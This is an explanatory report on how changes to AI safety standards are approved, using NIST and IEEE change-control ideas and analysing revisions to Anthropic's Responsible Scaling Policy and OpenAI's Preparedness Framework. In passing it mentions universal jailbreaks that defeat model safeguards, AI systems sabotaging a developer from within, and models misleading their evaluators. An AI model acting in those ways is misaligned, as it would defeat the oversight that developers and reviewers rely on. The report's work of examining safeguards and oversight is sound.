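# Independent Reviewers and Multi-Party Approval for Changes to AI Safety Standards

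## What changing a safety standard involves, and what makes a reviewer independent

An AI safety standard is a written rule on what must be true before anyone builds, uses or releases an AI system. Companies write such rules for themselves, legislatures enact them as law, and engineering committees publish them as technical standards. All three revise their rules, often for good reasons, since the technology changes quickly and an early rule may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a revision can also make a rule easier to satisfy. Other safety-critical fields guard against this by requiring several parties to approve a change and making reviewers independent of the people who want it.

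A hypothetical company is two weeks away from releasing a model. A security rule in its published policy requires hired hackers to spend thirty days before any release trying to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which anyone could run it). The company can release the model only if they fail. On day nineteen, the hackers get the weights through a contractor's laptop. A proper repair would take two months. The head of product instead proposes a small addition to the rule, so that the hackers must fail to copy the weights "through company-owned systems". The company would then pass, because the contractor owns the laptop.

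This company's policy is a safety framework, meaning a company's own published safety standard for severe risks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of the frameworks that twelve AI developers have issued since a 2024 summit in Seoul, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company can rewrite its framework as fast as its own procedures allow. To change the thirty-day test if it were in a statute or a technical standard, the head of product would have to persuade a legislature or regulator in the first case and a committee in the second. A company's own framework can also acquire legal weight, because California now requires large developers to publish one and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to maintain one.

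### Weakening, strengthening, clarifying, waiving

The head of product's wording is a weakening change because it allows something the old text would have stopped. Cutting the hackers' time from thirty days to ten would also weaken the rule, since the company would need less evidence to pass. A strengthening change makes the rule stricter, for instance by adding contractors' laptops to the test. A clarification makes the text easier to apply without changing any outcome.

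A waiver leaves the text of the standard unchanged. The company releases one model despite a failed test, but the next model still has to pass. NASA uses the word in this sense. Under *SWE-141*, a requirement in NASA's software handbook, an independent team must check the software of the largest and riskiest projects. A covered project that gets no money for the check must pay for it some other way or obtain a formal waiver. An outsider who sees a waiver knows that the company departed from the rule, whereas rewording the rule makes the company appear to have complied all along.

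One practical way to tell whether new wording weakens a rule is to apply both versions to known cases. The theft on day nineteen violates the old version but not the new one, so the change weakens the rule. The head of product would surely call the new wording a clarification, on the grounds that the rule was always about the company's own systems. The drafters may have meant that, but the change weakens the rule regardless of their intent.

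Real disputes look much the same. Google DeepMind's framework once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that a later version replaced the number and dates with a reference to historical rates, while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic was placing a new model at the third level of its safety scheme without having publicly defined the fourth, which it had promised in 2023 to do by then. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels work.

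A company's published safety standard may also not reflect what the company does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the possibility that a company tightens its internal processes while simplifying its published document, or does the reverse. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is adapting its standard or weakening it.

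### The steps of change control

Engineers manage changes to software and machinery through change control, a fixed series of steps. The US standards agency NIST sets out nine steps for computer systems in its *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011). Changing a written rule takes fewer steps in a similar order: someone proposes the change, someone sorts it by importance, reviewers examine it, approvers decide, and the organisation records and publishes the result.

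People sometimes skip the first step and change a standard without proposing anything. NIST describes such changes as not uncommon in computer systems, and they happen to safety frameworks too. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label, and two of the replacements materially changed a commitment. When someone does propose a change, the timing is worth checking. In this case, the head of product proposed it after the failed test and just before the release, when the company had the most to gain and the reviewers had the least time.

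Next, somebody decides how much scrutiny the change deserves. NIST lets organisations exempt some kinds of change or approve them in advance, such as routine antivirus updates, and fixing a typing error in a safety policy doesn't need a full review either. But whoever classifies changes has considerable power, because a change that weakens the standard can skip review if it is classed as "minor". It helps to set the categories before anyone proposes a particular change. Under Zhu's workable definition, a change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is (from "must" down to "may"), what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. The words "through company-owned systems" are therefore a material change, because they narrow the scope.

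Reviewers then work out what the change would do. NIST puts this analysis and a test of the change before approval. A written standard can't be tested the way software can, but reviewers can apply the new wording to past cases and plausible future ones. They are likely to miss problems if they see only the proposer's summary or the cases the proposer chose.

NIST recommends that a configuration control board approve changes, under a charter that sets its members, its quorum and the decisions it can make. Two members may be enough for a small system, while a high-impact one may call for at least three. Someone independent of the requester must always vet the change, so that nobody can both propose and approve it. This protection is weak if people who share the proposer's interest can form a quorum by themselves. Emergency changes can follow a faster process, with the board reviewing them as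 soon as practicable afterwards. A release date does not justify using this process.

The organisation also has to record the decision and keep the old text. NIST wants earlier versions kept for rollback and later audits. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that the framework's changelog covers four versions but that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can see what the company says it changed but cannot check it.

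Finally, a company can publish a justification (why it changed the text), a changelog (a list of changes, in varying detail) or a redline (the old text with every edit marked). These give a reader very different amounts of information. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. For eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes, the developers published some account of the changes short of a redline. They clearly identified 140 of the changes, gave only the general subject of another 134, and omitted the remaining 118. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause, as an example of a change that came with an explanation. That explanation was long, but by Zhu's count it omitted 27 of the revision's 86 material changes.

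Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it into another document. Where developers had published an account, they failed to identify 70 per cent of these changes clearly, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Zhu wrote the coding scheme, settled the disputed cases alone and otherwise relied on language models as coders. Two further models often differed from the original coding on whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced". On a sample of fifty items, though, both also classified more than half of the changes as not clearly announced, and more than three quarters of changes to existing commitments as weakenings. The gap between 70 and 52 per cent rests on only 54 strengthenings, but it appears in seven of the eight revisions.

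### Who holds a key

A key is an approval that a change needs before it can take effect. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) describes a similar control called dual authorization, under which changes "cannot occur unless two qualified individuals approve and implement" them, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*. Multi-party approval applies this idea to rules by requiring keys from two or more separate parties for a change.

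Suppose the invented company has also promised to ask an outside security laboratory about any change to the thirty-day test. The laboratory objects in writing, and the company changes the rule anyway. The laboratory was consulted but had no power to block the change. Similarly, on NIST's control boards, a vendor may advise on its own product but may not vote. Notification gives the other party even less influence. Under the EU code, Zhu notes, a company sends the European Commission's AI Office each update within five business days, which informs the regulator of a decision the company has already made. Review after the fact can have more effect, because an auditor or regulator may be able to make the company restore the old text. By then, however, the model has been released, and restoring the text will not recover any stolen weights.

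A required approval must also control whether a change takes effect. NIST pairs approval with limits on who is able to make a change, because otherwise a person could bypass the process. For a published policy, the equivalent questions are who can edit the page and whether staff would keep following the old text if the new one lacked an approval.

Counting independent approvals requires checking who has power over the people who sign. Suppose a company requires its head of security, its chief lawyer and a senior safety scientist to approve any change to its security rules, but the chief executive hires, pays and can dismiss all three. If the chief executive wants the change, the three signatures represent one person's decision and count as one approval.

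Now suppose the same three people answer to different authorities. The head of security still answers to the chief executive. The lawyer answers to a committee of the board, and only that committee can dismiss the lawyer. The scientist is paid by an outside body for a fixed term that the company cannot cut short. The chief executive must now persuade two people who can refuse without risking their jobs. This gives the company three independent approvals, counting the head of security's as the chief executive's. If the chief executive picks the committee's members, the number falls to two because the lawyer is no longer independent.

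Rules that split a task between people usually assume, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* puts it, that malicious collusion by two or more people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. That assumption is sensible for theft, but splitting a task protects much less against pressure from above, because one instruction can reach everyone without any collusion. NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorization, which makes collusion harder but doesn't reduce pressure from a boss they share. How much another approver adds depends on how separate that person's pressures and blind spots are from everyone else's.

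### What makes a reviewer independent

Structural independence is the independence a reviewer gets from their position, whatever their character. It has three parts:

- The reporting line is the chain of people who can direct, promote, pay or dismiss the reviewer.
- Funding is the question of who sets the budget for the review and who can cut it.
- Conflict-of-interest rules deal with the reviewer's own stakes, such as shares in the company or hopes of a job there.

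A company can write protections such as a reporting line into its policy, and an outsider can check them, but neither is possible with a reviewer's bravery. These protections don't guarantee that a reviewer will scrutinize a change, and a brave reviewer may resist pressure without any of them.

Software engineers have long worked with a similar definition. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers verification and validation: checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. The current edition, which IEEE (2025) published in August 2025, extends to systems, software and hardware. In an annex to the 2004 edition IEEE (2005) defined independence by three parameters, and NASA uses the same three in its handbook:

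- Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or test the ones they share.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review, chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report to programme management without the developers' permission.
- Financial independence means that an organisation independent of the developers controls the review budget, so that nobody can choke off the review by diverting its money.

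These parameters overlap with the three parts of structural independence but do not match them exactly. Managerial independence covers both the reporting line and the freedom to choose what to examine. That freedom matters because a reviewer whom only the board can dismiss is still not much use if the head of product decides which documents the reviewer sees. Technical independence guards against shared assumptions more than against pressure. IEEE's three parameters do not include conflicts of interest, which NASA covers with a separate requirement that there be no actual or perceived conflict between developer and reviewer.

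A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. In *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s gives an example. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, but it was not financially independent because the programme partly funded its checks.

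IEEE grades five common arrangements for checking, from a wholly separate organisation down to checkers who work beside the developers. The internal form, in which the developer uses its own staff, preferably from outside the project, is the most like an AI company's in-house safety review. IEEE warns that these checkers may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, that colleagues may pressure them, and that the development group controls their budget and may divert it when the schedule slips. The nuclear quality standard NQA-1 addresses that last problem. In the text reproduced by EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, people who verify safety work need direct access to responsible management and "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" where these conflict with safety. These texts concern people who check products and work, so applying them to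 people who check changes to rules takes a small step of judgement, but the pressures are recognisably the same.

### What the safeguards cost

The most obvious drawback of independent review is delay. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further a review team is from the developers, the longer its findings take to reach them. It also said that independent teams had caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that their presence made developers more careful. This was testimony, not measurement, but it came from an organisation that funded the reviews and dealt with the delays. Delay can also be dangerous. NIST tells organisations, in a safeguard reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response. An AI company would face that problem if it discovered a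 new danger and wanted a stricter rule the same day.

Each person whose approval is required can also block sound changes, including sound decisions to weaken the standard. For example, if hackers who get in nearly always do so in the first three weeks, the last ten days of the invented test use money that could go into better defences. One response is to require the extra approvals only for changes that weaken the standard and let strengthening changes through quickly. The protection then depends entirely on how changes are classified, and the head of product has a strong incentive to call the next proposal a clarification to avoid the extra approvals.

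Outside reviewers also tend to know less about the system. IEEE accepts internal review where the reviewers' knowledge of the system and its software outweighs the loss of objectivity. The National Academies committee listed a shorter learning curve and lower cost among the benefits of internal review. An outside reviewer of the thirty-day test may not know which machines hold the weights, and would have to ask the company.

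Having several approvers can also blur responsibility. With three, each may assume that another read the text closely, and after a failure each can blame the other two. NIST addresses this in dual authorization by holding both people accountable and requiring each to have the expertise to judge the change, which should exclude an executive who signs whatever the first approver has signed.

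## Anthropic: who approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times, including five times in 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

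### The amendment rule

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The officer is an employee who oversees how the company carries out the policy. The Board of Directors approves the changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can elect most of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

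A change therefore needs the Board's approval but not the Trust's. If the trustees object, the directors can hear their objections and still approve the change. The chief executive and the officer can also block a change by not proposing it. This includes changes that would make the policy stricter, since the rule gives directors and trustees no way to propose one themselves. In practice, a determined Board could tell its chief executive to propose one.

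How much the Board's approval protects the policy depends on who the directors are. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, counts seven seats. Common shareholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, which had given three to Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan; the fourth was empty in early October 2026. The chief executive breaks tied Board votes.

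While the Trust's fourth Board seat is empty, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can in principle propose weakening the policy, vote for the change and break a three-to-three tie in its favour, even if all three of the Trust's directors vote against it. Under NIST's guidance, by contrast, someone independent of the requester vets every change. If the fourth seat were filled, the Trust's directors would win the same vote by four to three. Nothing suggests that the Board has ever split this way over the policy. But Anthropic's change log doesn't include the Board's votes or the Trust's advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees have ever objected to a revision.

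These roles have hardly changed since 2023. The first version required the Board's approval after consultation with the Trust, and version 2.2 (May 2025) named the same two proposers as today. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish a new text before it took effect, while version 3.4 also allows publication on the day it takes effect.

The scope of the Board's approval has changed more. Under the first version, the Board approved the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic ended this in October 2024, saying its best tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. Version 3.0 then moved many of the company's safety goals into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with the Board and the Trust, but the policy doesn't require either of them, or anyone else outside management, to approve changes to it. The policy does include two useful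 promises about such changes. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot reach it, and it must discuss changes to the Roadmap in its next risk report.

The quality of the change log varies. In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one. Obsolete's complaint two months later was about this promise. Anthropic discloses the removal in the change log under the heading "Iterative Commitment", after announcing a new promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. In the shorter summary on its policy page, it mentioned the new promise but not the dropped one.

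### Decisions that need the Trust's approval

Two other decisions do require the Trust's approval, both connected with Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months to explain what dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them.

Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, Anthropic has had to consult the Board and obtain the Trust's approval when choosing the external reviewers who comment publicly on the reports. For changes to the policy itself, Anthropic must instead consult the Trust and obtain the Board's approval.

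The other involves what the policy calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. Suppose a new Claude model could help someone plan a cyberattack, and Anthropic wants to release it because a rival's model already gives the same help. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Trust. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must also approve the report.

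| Decision | Who must approve | Whom Anthropic consults or informs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the policy | Board | Trust (consulted) |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust (informed) |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, Board and Trust | – |
| Choosing external reviewers | Trust | Board (consulted) |

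Extra approvals make sense here, because a company can use the argument whenever a competitor is careless. However, the policy names nobody to decide when the argument plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer decide that themselves, they also decide whether the Trust gets a vote.

The Trust can also ask for an external review of any Risk Report. Anthropic must get an external review if the trustees judge that it has cut so much from a public report on its most capable models that readers cannot assess the report.

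All these powers are vulnerable because the Board can remove them by amending the policy. It must consult the Trust first but does not need its approval. If the trustees refused to approve a reviewer, the directors could remove the requirement for the trustees' approval. The change would be public, and the trustees could replace the directors they had elected.

### How independent the trustees are

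Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by loops. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Announcing the appointment, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. On this account, no executive decides whether a trustee stays, and no trustee gets richer when the share price rises. Owning no shares matters a good deal because the company is expected to be worth $1.5 trillion when it lists on the stock market, according to the Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

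Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for that listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less convinced of their AI safety expertise and sees the Trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. If he is right, that limits what consulting the trustees can achieve, because a trustee needs technical knowledge to notice that a small edit to a threshold has changed which models it covers.

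The Trust's main power is over the Board. It owns Class T shares, which carry no economic rights but elect directors. Under the original plan, which Anthropic's lawyers described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The shares also entitle the Trust to advance notice of certain important Board actions, but this right does not let it block them. The Trust's appointees became a majority of sitting directors only when Narasimhan joined, as Anthropic noted at the time.

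Under the S-1, the Trust will keep its power to elect and remove a majority of the Board after the listing. The seven co-founders, including both Amodeis, will together have 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. The Board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust appointed to the Board, but Version 3.4 does not require the committee's separate approval for policy changes. Stock exchange rules usually require the nominations and governance committee to be independent, but Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it.

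The Trust can stop changes to the safety policy only indirectly, though *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The trustees can choose directors who are likely to resist a weakening change and remove those who approve one, but by the time they remove anyone, the new text may already be in force. The directors don't take orders from the trustees, and they have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. In *Fortune*'s *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. One could ask the same about directors who are deciding whether to loosen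 the rules for a release.

The hardest part to assess is who can change the Trust itself. Anthropic's original account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and justified this by the Trust's experimental nature. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, and so had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was fair, because stockholders who can abolish the Trust's powers can overrule the trustees without persuading them.

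Before the S-1, loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. The listing will create a new class of shares that gives employees other than the co-founders votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right, the chief executive, who proposes changes to the policy and consults the Trust about them, belongs to one of the two groups that could together overrule the Trust. He would still need the employees' support, and many of them might refuse to back an obviously weaker safety policy.

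### Version 2.2: which thieves the company must stop

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its security had to keep from stealing a model. The change applied to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards mainly for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government at the highest level of skill. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A sophisticated insider was roughly anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's weights.

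The change weakened the standard, which no longer covered theft by an engineer with such access who copied the weights to sell them and had no connection to any government. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic argued in the change log that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft of the model. It reasoned that the few employees who could steal a model had little effect on this risk. It also said that the policy's other ASL-3 danger, AI systems sabotaging the company from within, generally did not depend on theft. Anthropic called the revision minor on its policy page and published a redline.

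Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just as it needed to meet it. The timing does look bad. Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but it didn't depend on the new model, so the company could have made the same argument months earlier, when no release was waiting on the answer. The point about small numbers is also weaker than it looks, because a single employee could give everyone the unguarded model by posting the weights online. The argument therefore depends on jailbreaks being the easier route.

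The Board approved this change under the amendment rule. The Trust's appointees were still a minority of directors at the time, so they could not have stopped it even if all of them had opposed it.

### Version 3.0: the promise to pause

The rewrite of February 24, 2026 was a much larger change. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own.

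Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

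If Anthropic is slightly ahead of a rival with poor safeguards, and its own safeguards are not ready for the model it has just trained, neither promise applies. The first requires a larger lead, and the second requires the rival to have better safeguards. The old policy required Anthropic to stop in this situation. The new one allows it to continue, but it must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. This is probably the most realistic of the three situations, and it is the one where the commitment became weaker. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remained free to pause in any circumstances, which was already true.

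Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged in the policy that this had not yet happened and said it wanted to prepare for it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as a gain in transparency and accountability. That claim has some merit, since the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the plans for external review were all new.

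The employee who led the rewrite gave a franker account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year and thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

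That reply is accurate, and it is the best argument for requiring a second party's approval. If the company can withdraw a promise to pause with only its own Board's approval, the promise restrains the company only while the Board wants it to. Requiring the Trust's approval would have made withdrawal harder but not impossible, since trustees persuaded by the collective action argument could have agreed. If they had, outsiders would have known that people with no shares in the company had examined the argument and accepted it.

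GovAI worried that other companies might now weaken their own commitments. The policy's lead author hoped other companies would make similar changes, because he thought the new approach reduced risk. They disagreed mainly about whether a promise to stop even if other companies don't is worth keeping, and less about what the new text allowed.

The changes were also harder to identify than they should have been. The change log for version 3.0 consists of a sentence describing it as a comprehensive rewrite and a link to the explanation that Zhu found incomplete. In May 2026, Anthropic's policy page had redlines for version 2.2 and for every revision after 3.0, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would have solved that problem.

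### Version 3.4: when AI speeds up AI research

The policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because such systems could make every other danger arrive sooner. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also meets it if automated research probably caused the acceleration. Anthropic has rewritten its definition of this acceleration twice since February 2026.

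Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the first in version 3.1. The difference is large because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

In July, version 3.4 also addressed what should count as normal progress. Anthropic now requires that it "observe or expect" a rate of progress double each of two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without a significant contribution from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such a contribution over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

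Anthropic's example of doubling uses "effective scaleup", its term for the growth in computing power multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. If each is threefold in a normal year, effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, so effective scaleup for that year is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

A chip shortage could slow progress without AI to threefold a year, while AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. Since 3 × 3 = 9, they would have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, but the field would be moving no faster than before. Version 3.4 excludes this case because the rate must be double both baselines. Anthropic explained in the change log that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that in this case the opposing forces might continue to cancel out.

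Whether this change weakened the policy depends on how one reads the earlier text. Version 3.0 compared progress with past years, which supports Anthropic's reading, and on that reading the new wording is mostly a clarification. A reader who thought the threshold measured how much AI contributes would conclude that the new wording excludes a case the old wording covered. That case is a reasonable concern, because a company in this position depends heavily on AI to build AI, and its progress could jump if the chip shortage ended.

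Anthropic wrote this definition while its own models were getting closer to meeting it. In February, it had said that ruling out that its models had reached an earlier version of the threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In July, it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It did disclose the revision in the change log and in the section on policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026).

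Anthropic soon reached the threshold even under the new wording. It said so in an amended S-1 on November 10, 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A definition limited to observed progress, without the word "expect", would have let the company wait. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported the announcement together with criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark. Their criticism went well beyond the definition and condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

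Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay apply, but meeting it does not by itself oblige the company to stop. The company's plan also calls for stronger measures at that point, including logs of all critical AI development work. External review becomes compulsory for any Risk Report on these models from which the company has removed important information.

### Outside reviewers and the yearly check

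Version 3.4 sets three criteria for the external reviewers. They need significant expertise in evaluating dangerous AI, including how a model might mislead its evaluators. They need incentives to be candid, so Anthropic should not pick a team that relies "entirely" on continued work with AI companies for its income, standing and success. They must also have no conflicts of interest.

The last test is the most precise. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation's reporting line must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no close personal relationship with anyone at the company. For example, if a reviewer's director is married to an Anthropic engineer, the organisation fails the test even if the director never reads the report. This is a good rule because a director can influence a review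 by deciding who does it or how long they have.

The other limits are looser. "Close relationships" means family, romantic partners and people who live together, so the limit does not cover old friends, former colleagues or people hoping for a job at Anthropic. A team that gets 90% of its income from AI companies is not ruled out either, because it does not depend on them "entirely". The policy also has no rule about who pays for the review. The Trust's approval may matter most in cases like these, since trustees can reject a reviewer who meets every written test.

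Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the Board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. At least one reviewer must see each section, but since July the policy has explicitly allowed the company to split the sections between several reviewers. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. The evaluation group METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

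The policy has outside reviewers assess Risk Reports but assigns no outside reviewer to assess proposed amendments. The reviewers cannot block a report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could ask for the minutes showing that the Board approved each change and that the Trust was consulted. The policy limits the check to procedure, so it does not cover whether a change made the policy worse. The three tests for external reviewers do not explicitly apply to this reviewer, and Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings.

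Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy illustrates the limits of checking only procedure. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also failed to design some tests to show the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. It judged that neither lapse had posed more than minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months, because frequent rounds had left too little time for thorough testing, and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates, because the science could not yet support a precise one. Both reasons are plausible, and the company deserves credit for disclosing the lapses. But a reviewer who checked only procedure would have recorded the three-day delay as a breach under the old text and found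 nothing wrong with it under the new one.

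## OpenAI: the Preparedness Framework and its safety committees

OpenAI wrote the latest version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework. Under the 2025 version, a change needs approval from only one person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal group gives advice first, and the board can reverse the decision afterwards.

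The framework covers three abilities an AI model might have: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

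### Who decides on a change

OpenAI has no rule on who may propose a change to its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designated person then decides.

The group cannot stop a change by voting against it or refusing to give a view. OpenAI states in the framework that leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or designee appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, so anyone who wants to stay must be reappointed by the person whose proposals they have been reviewing.

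The group makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and it settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model. These decisions matter because leaving a kind of attack out of a threat model can weaken the framework as much as raising a threshold would. But leadership has the right to act without the group, with no stated exception for these decisions.

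The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The full board may reverse a decision "where necessary", though OpenAI may already have released a model under the revised framework by then. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to show the committee a change before it takes effect.

| Party | Role in a change to the framework | Can it block the change? |
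|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews it and makes a recommendation | No |
| Chief executive or designee | Decides | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can review the decision and demand information | No |
| Full board | Can reverse the decision | Only afterwards |

One person can therefore approve a change to the framework, and that person may also have proposed it. At Anthropic, the chief executive at least needs the directors' approval.

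OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for more approvals when an engineer changes an important server than when the chief executive changes the definition of a dangerous model. Its security controls include "multi-person approval and review" of changes to critical infrastructure, along with full records and a way to undo each change.

The committee might have had a larger role, because OpenAI said in September 2024 that it was setting up an "integrated safety and security framework" for the committee to approve. OpenAI may have meant a document other than the Preparedness Framework, or the committee may have approved the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework without OpenAI saying so in that version. Either way, later changes to the Preparedness Framework don't need the committee's approval.

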